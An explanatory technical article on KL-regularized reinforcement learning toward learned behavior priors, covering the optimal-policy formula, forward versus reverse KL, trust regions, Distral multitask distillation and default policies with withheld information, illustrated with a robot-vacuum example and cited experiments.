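# KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Toward Learned Behavior Priors

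## How a penalty toward a reference policy changes what an agent learns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm makes actions that earn higher rewards more likely. KL-regularized reinforcement learning adds a penalty for acting differently from a chosen reference policy. The method developed in robotics and control theory, and developers of language models now use the same penalty to keep a model close to the one they started from. The effect of the penalty depends heavily on the choice of reference, as a two-action example shows.

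### The objective

At each step, a robot vacuum cleaner reads its sensors and either drives forward or turns. The readings make up its state, the movement it chooses is its action, and its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It earns a reward of 1 for each patch of dust it picks up. An episode is one cleaning run, from leaving the dock to coming back, and the return is the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ a little below 1 per step. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

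Now suppose the robot ships with a factory policy that nearly always drives forward. Call it the reference policy, π₀. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new policy π has moved away from it in a given situation:

KL(π || π₀) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

The divergence is a sum over actions. Each term is the new policy's probability of the action times the logarithm of that probability divided by the reference policy's. The sum is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If a robot always takes an action that the reference takes one time in a hundred, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, for each such decision.

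The KL-regularized objective subtracts this divergence from the reward at every step t:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( rₜ − β KLₜ ) ]

The KL coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) point out in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that rescaling the rewards can absorb this coefficient, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

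### The best policy for a single decision

With one decision and known rewards r(a), the problem has an exact solution. The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for the requirement that probabilities sum to one, then sets the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

r(a) − β ( log( π(a) / π₀(a) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

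Only the reward and the log ratio differ from action to action. Everything else is a constant, so log π(a) equals log π₀(a) + r(a)/β plus that constant. Exponentiating gives

π⋆(a) = π₀(a) exp( r(a)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a) exp( r(a)/β )

The optimal policy π⋆ assigns probabilities proportional to the reference policy's probabilities times exp(reward/β). Schulman and colleagues reach the same formula by rearranging the objective into β log Z − β KL(π || π⋆), which holds for any policy π. This form also shows that a policy falls short of the best attainable score by β times its divergence from π⋆.

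In one corner of the room, the robot's factory policy drives forward with probability 0.99 and turns with probability 0.01. The robot finds nothing if it drives forward, but if it turns, it finds a patch of dust worth a reward of 1.

| β | Probability of turning | Divergence (nats) | Penalty paid | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.218 | 50% | 1.6 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
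| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

At β = 0.5 the robot leaves most of the dust. This is optimal for the problem as posed, because turning every time would earn a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.5 × 4.6 = 2.3. At β = 0.1 the penalty for turning every time is only 0.46, and doing so is nearly optimal. The shift between the two behaviors is fairly abrupt because β appears inside an exponential.

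*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) examines the ratio between two actions' probabilities under the optimal policy, in which Z cancels. This ratio equals the reference policy's ratio multiplied by a factor that is exponential in the difference between the actions' rewards. When the rewards are equal, the factor is 1, so the optimal policy keeps the reference's ratio at any β. For example, if the robot could reach equally good dust by turning left or right, and the factory policy turned left nine times as often, the optimal policy would keep that nine-to-one preference however weak the penalty became. An action with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

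### Several steps

Over a whole episode the agent must also count the rewards and penalties that follow from an action. A soft Q-value does that bookkeeping. It is the reward for taking action a in state s, plus the discounted value of the next state s′, with all later penalties already subtracted:

Q⋆(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ V⋆(s′) ]

V⋆(s) = β log Σ π₀(a|s) exp( Q⋆(s,a)/β )

π⋆(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp( ( Q⋆(s,a) − V⋆(s) ) / β )

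The last line is the one-step solution with Q⋆ in place of the reward. "Soft" refers to V⋆, which replaces the maximum over actions in ordinary Q-learning. As β shrinks, V⋆ approaches that maximum, and as β grows, it approaches the average value of actions drawn from the reference policy. When episodes have a fixed length, one can compute all this backward from the final step, as *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) does for text, where each action is the next token.

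Penalties add up along a path, which matters for any task that requires sustained unusual behavior. Suppose the dust is two turns away, so that the first turn earns nothing and the second earns 1. The reference makes each turn with probability 0.01, driving forward at either point ends the run with nothing, and there is no discounting. With β = 0.1, the state after the first turn has value 0.54, as in the table's last row. The robot therefore makes the first turn with probability 69%, compared with near certainty when a single turn was enough. With β = 0.5, the probability stays close to the reference's 1%.

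### Why the order of the KL matters

KL divergence is not symmetric. The objective above uses KL(policy || reference), often called "reverse" KL, which averages over what the new policy does. Swapping the arguments gives KL(reference || policy), often called "forward" KL, which averages over what the reference does.

Suppose a new policy gives 10% of its probability to an action that the reference never takes and scales the probabilities of all other actions by 0.9. The policy-first penalty is infinite because it includes the term 0.1 × log(0.1/0). The reference-first penalty gives the new action zero weight, so it is only log(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats. If the policy instead drops an action that the reference takes 10% of the time and scales up the rest, the policy-first penalty is about 0.105 nats and the reference-first penalty is infinite. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains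 that the policy-first penalty discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference, while the reference-first penalty discourages giving too little probability to outputs that the reference supports.

The two penalties also lead to different optimal policies. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) derive the reference-first solution, which gives action a the probability π₀(a) × β / (c − r(a)), with the constant c chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. They also note that this objective splits into a reward term and a term for imitating the reference's behavior. For the robot in its corner, one turn away from the dust, their formula gives a 51% chance of turning at β = 0.5, compared with 7% under the policy-first penalty. At β = 0.1, the chance is 90%, compared with 99.6%. In this example, the reference-first penalty makes the rare action much more likely at the higher β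 and keeps more probability on the habitual action at the lower β.

That protection weakens as β falls. At β = 0.001, the reference-first optimum gives driving forward a probability of only about 0.1%. GX-Chen and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on the usual labels, "mode-seeking" for policy-first and "mass-covering" for reference-first. They show that with a small coefficient, or with equal rewards for all correct answers, the optimum under either order tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region.

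### Entropy bonus, trust region and lasting prior

The same formula turns up in three lines of work with quite different purposes, and the difference lies in the reference.

With a uniform reference, which gives every action the same probability, the policy-first divergence equals a constant minus the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are. The penalty therefore acts as a bonus for randomness. In *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) explain that such a bonus is usually added to help exploration, by keeping the policy from collapsing onto a single action too early, and to make behavior more robust to disturbances. They also find a uniform target hard to motivate when the action space is large, since most random motions of a many-jointed body are useless. If the robot's reference were split evenly between driving forward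 and turning, the probability of turning at β = 0.5 would be 88%, compared with 7% under the factory reference.

A trust region resets the reference to the latest policy after every update. This keeps each update small and training stable, but the changes accumulate. With β = 0.5 and exact updates, the robot's probability of turning goes from 1% to 7%, then 36%, 80%, 97% and 99.6%. These five updates give exactly the same probability as one fixed reference at β = 0.1, and further updates bring it closer to 100%. In *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) prove the general result that an exact version of TRPO, a widely used trust-region algorithm, converges to the optimal policy of the unpenalized problem.

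In an experiment by Neu and colleagues, an agent on a grid could collect rewards of 5, 50 or 200, with the largest farthest from the start, while it learned how its moves worked. At intermediate penalty weights, methods that updated the reference or relaxed the penalty over time sometimes found the path to the 200. A fixed uniform reference with a fixed weight never produced the optimal policy at any setting they tried. They conclude that fixing both is a bad choice, which is fair if the goal is only the highest reward. But the penalty is supposed to keep the agent from the unpenalized optimum when the reference is meant to go on shaping behavior.

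*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this use, an informative reference with lasting influence, from the others. Its "behavior prior" holds knowledge about what good solutions look like, and it both narrows the search and shapes the final policy. Galashov and colleagues, who call theirs a "default policy", give the example of a simulated humanoid that has to walk whatever its destination. If the reference policy can already walk, the agent only has to learn from the reward where to go. Such a reference can be learned, for instance by distilling the agent's solutions to many tasks into one policy, and it can keep changing during training. It still has a lasting influence if something prevents it from just copying the agent.

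Some methods fall between a trust region and a lasting prior. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) penalizes divergence from the initial model with weight α and from the current policy with weight 1 − α, and shows that the two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty toward a blend of the two policies. On the robot's problem, repeating the exact update converges to the same policy as a fixed reference with coefficient α × β. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.5, that policy turns 99.6% of the time, the same result as a fixed reference with β = 0.1. Any positive α keeps the policy partly anchored to the initial model, and α = 0 removes that anchor. Zhang and Ba use a moving average of the policy's past parameters as the reference, and Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, uses whichever recent version of the model generated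 the training data. In both methods the reference moves with the policy, so a small divergence late in training is not evidence that the agent still resembles its starting point.

### Imitation priors, RL priors and anchoring strength

Informative reference policies come mainly from imitation or reinforcement learning. An imitation prior is a reference policy trained to predict recorded behavior, usually human. Examples include a robot controller cloned from demonstrations and a language model pretrained on human text. An RL prior is a reference policy trained on reward, or distilled from policies that were. Many real cases are mixed. A model trained first to imitate and then on reward counts as an RL prior under this definition, though much of its behavior still comes from imitation.

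The exponential formula depends only on the reference's probabilities, not on how they were learned. The two kinds of prior therefore constrain later training differently only to the extent that imitation and reward training tend to produce different probabilities. Imitation sets them roughly by frequency in the data, so the policy still occasionally takes an action that people occasionally take. Reward training sets them by payoff and can make an ordinary action very unlikely. After training at β = 0.1, the vacuum cleaner drives forward in that corner with probability 0.45%. If that policy becomes the reference for a new job in which driving forward is right, always driving forward there means a KL divergence of about 5.4 nats from the reference, compared with 0.01 from the factory policy.

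Like priors trained with RL, priors cloned from demonstrations can be sharp. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes cloned policies whose spread shrinks toward zero, which makes the KL term explode and training unstable. For two Gaussian action distributions of equal width, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. A shift of 0.1 therefore gives a divergence of 0.5 nats when the standard deviation is 0.1 and 50 nats when it is 0.01. The penalty is 100 times larger in the second case, though the controller's preferred action may be no better.

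Comparing priors therefore requires a two-part definition of anchoring strength: how much of the reference's behavior survives further training at a given gain in reward, and how many nats of KL divergence a given departure produces. Anchoring can be strong by one measure and weak by the other. Turning every time puts the robot 4.6 nats from the reference, which sounds like a strong anchor, but at β = 0.1 the reward outweighs the penalty and less than half a percent of the forward habit remains. A preference between two equally rewarded actions can survive in full even if changing it would add very little divergence.

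Anchoring strength is defined for a given gain in reward because using the same β does not make two experiments comparable. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, and a policy may preserve the old behavior only because it has barely learned the new task. He and colleagues handle a similar problem by plotting reward against divergence from the initial model, which lets them compare methods across a range of divergences. To show anchoring strength, the plot also needs a direct measure of the behavior someone hoped to keep, because the divergence does not weight changes in probability by how much anyone cares about the behavior they affect.

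## Learning one default policy from several tasks

An agent that has to solve several related tasks can learn an RL prior while it learns the tasks. The best-known method for this is *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017), short for "distill and transfer learning". The usual alternative was to train one neural network on all the tasks at once, which often worked worse than training on each task alone. Teh and colleagues suspected that updates for different tasks interfered with each other, and that one task could dominate the network if its rewards were on a different scale. In Distral, each task has its own policy, and all the tasks share a default policy, which serves as the prior. A KL penalty pulls each task policy toward the default policy, which is itself trained by distilling the task policies.

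### The objective and its two updates

The tasks have the same states and actions but different rewards, and actions may have different effects in each. Write πᵢ for the policy of task i, rᵢ for its reward and π₀ for the default policy. Distral maximizes one objective over all the policies, including the default:

J = Σᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rᵢ − β log( πᵢ(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ) − η log πᵢ(a|s) ) ]

The outer sum runs over tasks, and the expectation is over episodes in which the agent follows πᵢ. Averaged over actions, the β term is the policy-first KL penalty from the previous section. The η term is an entropy bonus. (In the paper's own notation, β stands for something else, the inverse of the sum of these two weights.)

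Hold the default fixed, and the objective splits into a separate problem for each task. The solution has the familiar exponential form:

πᵢ(a|s) = π₀(a|s)^α exp( ( Qᵢ(s,a) − Vᵢ(s) ) / (β + η) ), where α = β / (β + η)

Qᵢ and Vᵢ are soft values as before, but they now include both penalties. The new exponent α flattens the default when it is below 1. Without an entropy bonus, α is 1 and the formula reduces to the one for a single task with a given reference. With equal weights, α is 1/2, so a default that favors driving forward by 99 to 1 counts as favoring it by only about 10 to 1.

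Now hold the task policies fixed instead. The default appears in only one term:

β Σᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ log π₀(a|s) ]

Apart from the factor β, this is the log-likelihood that the default assigns to the actions the task policies take. Maximizing it is the same fitting problem as cloning a controller from demonstrations, with the task policies as the demonstrators. The solution is a mixture of the task policies. Tirumala and colleagues write it for a default that sees the history x of the episode so far but not the task:

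π₀(a|x) = Σᵢ p(i|x) πᵢ(a|x)

The weight p(i|x) is the probability that the agent is working on task i, given the history x. Running this default produces the same behavior as picking a task at random and running its policy.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner has two equally common jobs. At a certain corner, its policy for job A turns 90% of the time and its policy for job B turns 10% of the time. If the history gives no evidence about which job the robot is doing, the default policy turns half the time. But if policy A had a 60% chance of making the robot's previous move and policy B had a 20% chance, job A is three times as likely as job B, and the default turns with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. A default that depends only on the current state weights each policy by how often it visits that state, with later visits discounted. With either kind of default, an action that only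 one task needs keeps some probability, which limits the penalty in nats for taking it.

### Why the method needs more than one task

With one task and no entropy bonus, the best default is an exact copy of the task policy, which makes the penalty zero and leaves only the reward. Alternating the two updates amounts to the trust region of the previous section. The policy becomes greedy, always taking the action with the highest expected return, and the policy it started from has no lasting effect.

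An entropy bonus keeps the policy from becoming greedy, but it does not keep it close to the starting policy. With β and η both at 0.5, the same updates raise the vacuum cleaner's probability of turning from 1% to 21%, then 59%, then 76%, and it eventually settles at 88%. It would settle there from any starting policy that gives both actions some probability. A fixed uniform reference at β = 0.5 also gives 88%.

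The penalty persists where tasks disagree. Suppose the dust is around the corner in one task and straight ahead in the other, with a reward of 1 in both. At β = 0.5 and with no entropy bonus, the updates bring the default to an even split between turning and going straight. The first task's policy then turns 88% of the time and the second's 12%, and both keep incurring a penalty throughout training. At a corner where both tasks reward turning, the task policies and the default all become greedy together, just as with one task. A Distral default therefore keeps restraining the tasks it was learned from only where they differ, but it restrains a new task most strongly where the old tasks agreed.

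Teh and colleagues had a more practical reason for the entropy bonus. If one task is easy and the others have sparse rewards, the easy one gets solved first. Every task policy can then converge on that solution before the other tasks have produced any reward, and greedy policies explore too little to find those rewards later. Tirumala and colleagues add that if the default policy has all the information the agent has, its best solution is to copy the agent, however many tasks there are. These methods therefore withhold the task from the default policy.

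### Separate networks or two columns

Alternating between the two updates can be slow with neural networks, so Teh and colleagues updated all the policies together by gradient ascent in their larger experiments. In the simplest design, the default policy and each task policy have separate networks. The default then influences a task policy only through the penalty, and it learns only by imitating the task policies.

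The two-column design builds the formula for the optimal task policy into the network. A shared column gives each action a score h(a|s), a task column gives a correction fᵢ(a|s), and the task policy combines them:

πᵢ(a|s) ∝ exp( α h(a|s) + fᵢ(a|s) / (β + η) )

The default policy exponentiates and normalizes only the shared scores. Any update to the shared column immediately changes every task policy. This speeds up transfer, but Teh and colleagues warn that transfer can happen too quickly and cut short exploration on individual tasks.

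In the two-column version, the gradient for the shared column has two parts. One moves the default toward the average of the task policies, as distillation does. The other is an ordinary policy gradient, which raises the scores of actions that led to reward in any of the tasks. Reward therefore trains the default both directly and through the policies it imitates.

### What the experiments found

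Teh and colleagues began with a small grid of two rooms joined by a corridor. The goal was in a different random place in each task. The reward was -0.1 per step, -0.5 for running into a wall and +1 for reaching the goal. The default policy took the agent's position, previous action and previous reward as input. Training alternated soft Q-learning with distillation and used no entropy bonus. The agents learned faster than agents trained separately on each task and ended with better policies.

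In the corridor, the default learned to keep moving in the direction the agent was already going. An agent heading right probably has its goal in the right-hand room, so the mixture formula gives most of the weight to the policies that go right. A default that saw only the position would have mixed left and right moves there, and would have been much less helpful for crossing.

The larger experiments used DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D environment. Every agent learned with A3C, in which many parallel workers gather experience for the same policy. Teh and colleagues tested four versions of Distral, with one or two columns and with or without the entropy bonus. The three baselines were separate A3C training on each task, a single A3C policy for all tasks, and a two-column network without the KL penalty. Each algorithm ran four times with each of nine hyperparameter settings.

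| Tasks | How much the tasks differ | Distral compared with the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mazes, each with a fixed layout | Little | Faster learning and higher final scores than all three |
| 4 navigation and memory tasks, with a new map every episode | Moderately | Higher final scores and more stable training |
| 8 laser-tag levels with varied maps, opponents and skills | A lot | Clearly better than one A3C policy for all tasks, but not significantly better than separate training |

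On the mazes, the multitask baselines learned well in some runs but failed or deteriorated in others. The paper's learning curves show only the best of nine settings for each algorithm, and choosing that setting from four runs each can make an algorithm look better by luck. The plots of all 36 runs per algorithm are better evidence, and they also show a larger share of Distral's runs reaching good scores. The Distral version with two columns and an entropy bonus was the most reliable.

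The versions without the entropy bonus learned the mazes faster but ended with worse performance, which Teh and colleagues attribute to too little exploration late in training. However, the default policies learned without the bonus did better when run on their own. Teh and colleagues suggest this is because the bonus lets the task policies move further from the default. The setting that gives the best task policies may therefore not give the best default, which matters if the default will be reused.

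Two columns were best on the mazes and navigation tasks, but one column was better on laser tag, especially early in training. Some laser-tag levels required skills, such as jumping, that others did not, and separate networks could learn task-specific features from the start. The laser-tag result also limits what the paper shows overall, because Distral avoided most of the harm of training on dissimilar tasks together but gained little benefit from it.

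A small later test supports the same conclusion. *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (Le and Ta, 2023) compared Distral with separate training on three grid worlds, with six random seeds each. Where two tasks shared a long zigzag corridor, Distral's average return was 4.4, against 1.5 for separate training and 6.4 for the best possible policies. In a maze whose three goals called for conflicting routes, Distral averaged 0.1 and separate training −0.7, a difference well within the spread between seeds, and the best possible return was 7.3. Le and Ta designed the third world, two unconnected mazes, to leave almost nothing worth sharing, but Distral still helped, averaging −4.6 against −7.6. An agent that started in the wrong maze did best by not hitting walls, and that habit was useful in both tasks.

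### What makes a default policy useful

Moskovitz, Arbel and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an Understanding of Default Policies in Multitask Policy Optimization*, ask how good a default policy must be to help. They measure the distance between the default and a task's optimal policy. If the optimal policy always takes one particular action in each state, this distance is the total probability that the default gives to the other actions. They use a uniform default for comparison.

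Let p be the default's probability for the optimal action and |A| the number of actions. The bound on the number of updates needed to reach a given accuracy is proportional to the square of

κ = 2|A|p / ( 2|A|p − 1 )

averaged over states. A uniform default has p = 1/|A|, which makes κ equal to 2. The default improves on this when p is above 1/|A|, so it only has to favor the right action more than chance would. With four actions, raising p from 25% to 50% in every state cuts the bound by a little more than half, and a perfect default cuts it by about two-thirds. When p falls to 12.5%, the bound no longer guarantees anything.

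Moskovitz and colleagues call the gains over a uniform default relatively small. Their result is a worst-case guarantee for simple policies with exact gradients, and it uses the reference-first penalty, whereas Distral uses the policy-first one, so it doesn't prove that Distral works. The condition it gives is still sensible, since a penalty toward a default that is wrong more often than chance is unlikely to speed up learning.

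For a family of tasks, the default that minimizes the average distance in this theory always takes the most common optimal action in each state. The paper says that the same holds when KL divergence, in either order, replaces this distance, but that contradicts the mixture formula, which is correct. Suppose that two out of three tasks require going left and the third requires going right. A default that always goes left has an infinite divergence from the third task's policy, while the mixture, which goes left two-thirds of the time, has an average divergence of 0.64 nats. A policy-first penalty toward the always-left default would rule out the third task's solution.

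In practice, Moskovitz and colleagues avoid the problem by softening the default and sharpening it gradually as the number of tasks grows. They tested this on a small decision tree in which the agent repeatedly goes left or right. The reward moves between a few leaves of one subtree, so every solution starts with the same choices. Across five consecutive tasks and 20 random seeds, their method found the rewards more consistently than Distral or a plain KL penalty in either direction.

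The difference came largely from when each method updated the default. Distral and the other KL methods distill from task policies throughout training, including early on, when those policies are still close to random. When Moskovitz and colleagues kept using the default but updated it only later in each task, the final reward rose, and it dropped slightly only when they left too little time for the update. The test is tiny and its structure suits their method, but the problem is general because the maximum-likelihood update copies bad behavior as well as good.

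When tasks arrive one after another, the default policy can also overfit to the latest one. *Minimum Description Length Control* (Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a simulated cart that has to balance a pole or swing it upright. An unconstrained default essentially copied the last task's policy. An agent whose last task was swinging the pole up did very well on a harder version of that task, but one whose last task was balancing never learned to swing the pole up.

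Their remedy is to train the default on the solutions to all earlier tasks and penalize it for complexity, so that it drops inputs that barely help predict the agent's actions. On the same tasks, performance improved markedly as the agent saw more of them. They also prove that, averaged over K tasks, the default's shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, so quadrupling the number of tasks halves the bound. The proof assumes that tasks are drawn independently from one distribution and that the default always gives an optimal action at least some minimum probability. A default that has become greedy on early tasks violates the second assumption when a later task has a different optimal action.

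### Distillation since 2025, and what the loss leaves open

Recent work in robotics often distills task policies into one policy and then trains from there, without a continuing penalty for moving away from it. In *Parkour in the Wild*, Rudin, He and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train nine expert policies for a four-legged robot, each on one type of terrain. They then let a single student policy control the robot in simulation and trained it to match what the expert for that terrain would have done. The student performed worse than the individual experts and handled unfamiliar terrain poorly. Further reinforcement learning, on the nine original terrains and 15 scans of real rubble and similar sites, improved it on the basic terrains and let it cross more complex ones. This stage had no reward for staying close to the distilled policy, and the robot kept its old skills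 because the original terrains remained in the training set.

Rudin and colleagues attribute the student's weakness to different terrains requiring quite different motions. Their loss, the squared difference between the student's action and the expert's, probably made this worse. When the student cannot tell two terrains apart, the average of the two experts' actions minimizes this loss, but an action halfway between a jump and a crouch may be useless on both terrains. Distral's mixture would instead keep some probability on each expert's action.

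The order of the KL matters for distillation too. *Distral* trains the default to minimize KL(task policy || default), which produces a mixture of the task policies. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) uses the opposite order for language models. The student generates text, the teacher for that task scores it, and training minimizes KL(student || teacher). With one teacher per prompt and a student that can tell the tasks apart, both orders have the same ideal solution. If the student cannot tell two tasks apart, minimizing KL(student || teacher) leads to a normalized geometric mean of the teachers. Suppose one teacher chooses an action half the time and another chooses it one time in 10,000. An even mixture gives the action a probability of 25%, and the geometric mean gives it about 1%. Using the geometric mean as the default would therefore penalize the action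 much more heavily in any later task that needed it.

One policy can also be trained on many tasks without distillation. *AlphaNIST* (2026) trains a single robot policy on threading, gear meshing and insertion with standard reinforcement learning and no specialist policies. All three tasks use the same binary reward for bringing the parts close enough to their final position, which removes the mismatch in reward scales that concerned Teh and colleagues. *A robust and compliant robotic assembly control strategy for batch precision assembly* (2025) also starts with one jointly trained policy, but that policy needs a label for the type of fit between the parts. Distilling it into a network that does not take the label as input gives a controller for parts whose fit is unknown.

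In all the robot examples so far, the behavior was originally learned from reward. In *Distillation for Efficient Multitask Manipulation Policies via Conditional Flow Matching*, Deshmukh, Mahdi and colleagues (2026) instead distilled eight robot-arm policies that had learned only from demonstrations, 100 for each task, into one student policy. The student learned from both these experts and the original demonstrations. It succeeded in 79.5% of trials, compared with 64.4% for the experts and 61.4% for a single policy trained directly on all the demonstrations. Success at opening a fridge rose from 46% to 77%, but success at opening a box fell from 99% to 83%. Because no stage used reward, the student is an imitation prior in this report's terms, although it was made by the same general method of training experts and merging them.

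The training loss is therefore the same for both kinds of prior. With separate networks, a Distral default learns entirely by imitation, and it counts as an RL prior only because the policies it imitates learned from reward. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares policy distillation with behavior cloning and notes that a teacher can supply targets for any state, however the student reached it. A recording of a person contains only the actions that person took in the situations they encountered, so distillation can cover more situations than cloning from a fixed set of recordings. Whether the resulting default is broad or sharp depends on the teachers and how much they disagree, and even a mixture of greedy policies is broad in states where their tasks call for different actions.

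## Default policies that see less than the agent

Distral withholds the task's identity from its default policy. Galashov and colleagues generalize this to information asymmetry, in which the designer chooses which parts of the agent's observations to withhold. For example, a walking robot's default policy might receive the joint angles but not the destination. This choice determines which habits the default policy can learn, and therefore which habits the KL penalty encourages the agent to keep.

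### Why the default must lack something

Split everything the agent has observed so far into d, which the default policy also receives, and g, which only the agent receives. The objective is the usual one, except that the two policies have different inputs:

J = E[ Σ γᵗ ( rₜ − β KL( π(a|d,g) || π₀(a|d) ) ) ]

If g is empty, the default simply copies the agent, as it does in Distral with a single task, and has no lasting pull.

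If g contains something, the default has to give the same action probabilities in all situations that share the same d. The best default is again a mixture, this time of the agent's own behavior across those situations:

π₀(a|d) = E[ π(a|d,g) | d ]

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner has a map of where the dust is, but its default policy receives only the bumper and wall-distance readings. The robot backs up after hitting a wall no matter where the dust is, so the default learns to back up too, with near certainty. At a junction where the dust is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the default turns each way with probability 50%.

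The penalty also affects the agent, which incurs it when following the map at the junction but not when backing up. Among equally rewarding solutions, the objective therefore favors those that depend least on the information hidden from the default policy. Tirumala and colleagues suggest that this may help an agent handle goals it never met in training.

### The training loop

Galashov and colleagues train three networks together: the agent's policy, the default policy and a critic, which estimates Q-values. Many copies of the agent act in parallel and store their experience. A central learner then repeatedly draws short segments of it and carries out four steps:

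1. It computes the KL divergence between the agent and the default at each step of the segment.
2. It trains the critic to predict the rewards in the segment, minus β times these divergences, plus the critic's own estimate of the value of what follows.
3. It adjusts the agent's policy to raise the critic's estimate minus β times the current divergence.
4. It adjusts the default policy to lower the same divergence.

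Steps 3 and 4 reduce the same quantity, step 3 by moving the agent toward the default and step 4 by moving the default toward the agent. Step 4 is the same kind of distillation that Distral uses. Tirumala and colleagues use nearly the same loop but compute the agent's penalty with a slightly out-of-date copy of the default, which made learning more stable.

### A price on hidden information

Galashov and colleagues also show that the penalty limits how much the hidden information can influence the agent's actions. Mutual information measures, in nats, how much one variable reveals about another. Here the relevant quantity is how much g reveals about the action once d is known:

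I(g; a | d) = E[ log( π(a|d,g) / π̄(a|d) ) ]

The policy π̄ is the agent's policy averaged over g. The expected KL penalty has the same form, with π₀ in place of π̄. Multiplying and dividing by π̄ inside the logarithm splits the penalty into two parts:

E[ KL( π || π₀ ) ] = I(g; a | d) + E[ KL( π̄ || π₀ ) ]

The last term is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. The penalty is therefore an upper bound on the mutual information, and the two are equal when the default is the average policy. Researchers call this kind of limit an information bottleneck.

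At the junction, a default that turns each way half the time gives every correct turn a KL penalty of log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the information in a choice between two equally likely directions. If the default turned left 90% of the time, the average penalty would be 1.20 nats, of which 0.69 would still be information and 0.51 would come from the default's poor fit.

A well-fitted default therefore constrains the agent fairly weakly on the goals the default was trained on. With four equally likely goals, the KL penalty for using the hidden goal is at most log 4, or 1.39 nats, per decision on average, compared with 4.6 nats for a turn that the factory policy makes one time in a hundred. This limit does not apply to a new goal that requires an action none of the old ones did.

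### What different inputs teach

Tirumala and colleagues tested different inputs for the default policy on a simulated four-legged walker called the ant. In each episode, the ant had to push a box to one target and walk to another, and all positions were random. Each part earned a reward of 10, and doing both earned a further 50. Agents easily settled for the walking reward and never discovered the reward for moving the box.

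When the trained priors were run on their own, one that received only body readings, such as joint positions and velocities, wandered in no particular direction. A prior that also received the box position walked to the box and pushed it around. A prior that received the target positions instead of the box position walked toward the targets.

The agent learned fastest with the body-and-box prior. This is probably because an ant that keeps pushing the box will eventually push it onto its target. A prior with all of the agent's inputs did worse than those with only some. But the ranking depends on the task. Tirumala and colleagues point out that a prior that moves the ant toward the targets might be better if the agent lost reward for touching the box.

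In an experiment with a humanoid following a moving target, the agent incurred most of the KL penalty when it had to turn. The prior received only body readings. While the humanoid walked toward a target, the KL divergence stayed low because the next part of a stride is largely predictable from the body's current motion. The divergence spiked each time a new target appeared and the humanoid had to turn, then fell as it settled into a new stride. The prior could not anticipate these turns because body readings contain no information about where the next target will be.

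Galashov and colleagues found that learning sped up greatly when rewards were sparse and the body was complex, but little or not at all when rewards were dense or the body was simple. On a moving-target task with a four-legged walker, penalizing the agent for departing from a default policy that saw only body readings worked better than penalizing it for departing from an older copy of itself. This suggests that withholding information from the default helps, beyond the steadying effect of a slowly changing reference. Swapping the two policies in the KL term made no significant difference on that task.

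A default can help even if it receives no input. Galashov and colleagues trained agents that could choose among 648 actions on DMLab-30, a set of 30 DeepMind Lab tasks. One default was a learned probability for each action, the same in every situation. Agents did better with it than with a uniform default. It moved forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%, and it tended to turn right, which can keep an agent from going in circles in a maze. The gain disappeared when the agents used a much smaller, hand-picked set of actions that already favored moving forward.

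A default policy learned on one task can also be reused on another. Galashov and colleagues used several to train the four-legged walker to move a box and then go to a target, and all of them sped up learning. A default from a box-moving task helped more than a default from a walking task, and it helped most when its inputs included the box's position.

### Memory

A designer can also give or withhold memory. Suppose the dust is on the same side at three junctions in a row. A default without memory gives both sides equal probability at every junction, so three correct turns incur a penalty of 2.1 nats. A default that remembers the first turn can predict the other two, which reduces the total to 0.69 nats. More generally, suppose the goal stays the same all episode and a default with the full history fits the agent exactly. The expected undiscounted penalty for the whole episode is then at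 most the logarithm of the number of goals, because actions that depend on the goal also reveal it.

Tirumala and colleagues tested memory with a simulated point that had to visit four targets in a changing order. During training, the next target depended on the previous two, with one candidate usually 90% likely and another 10%. Only the agent received the next target's identity. A default policy that remembers the last two targets can match the agent's choices to within an average KL divergence of 0.33 nats per choice. For a default that uses only the current target, the other three are equally likely, and the average rises to 1.10 nats.

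One experiment compared a default policy without memory to one that used an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries information from step to step. Run on their own, both policies traveled from target to target. The one without memory visited the targets about equally often, whereas the LSTM closely reproduced the order of visits in the training data.

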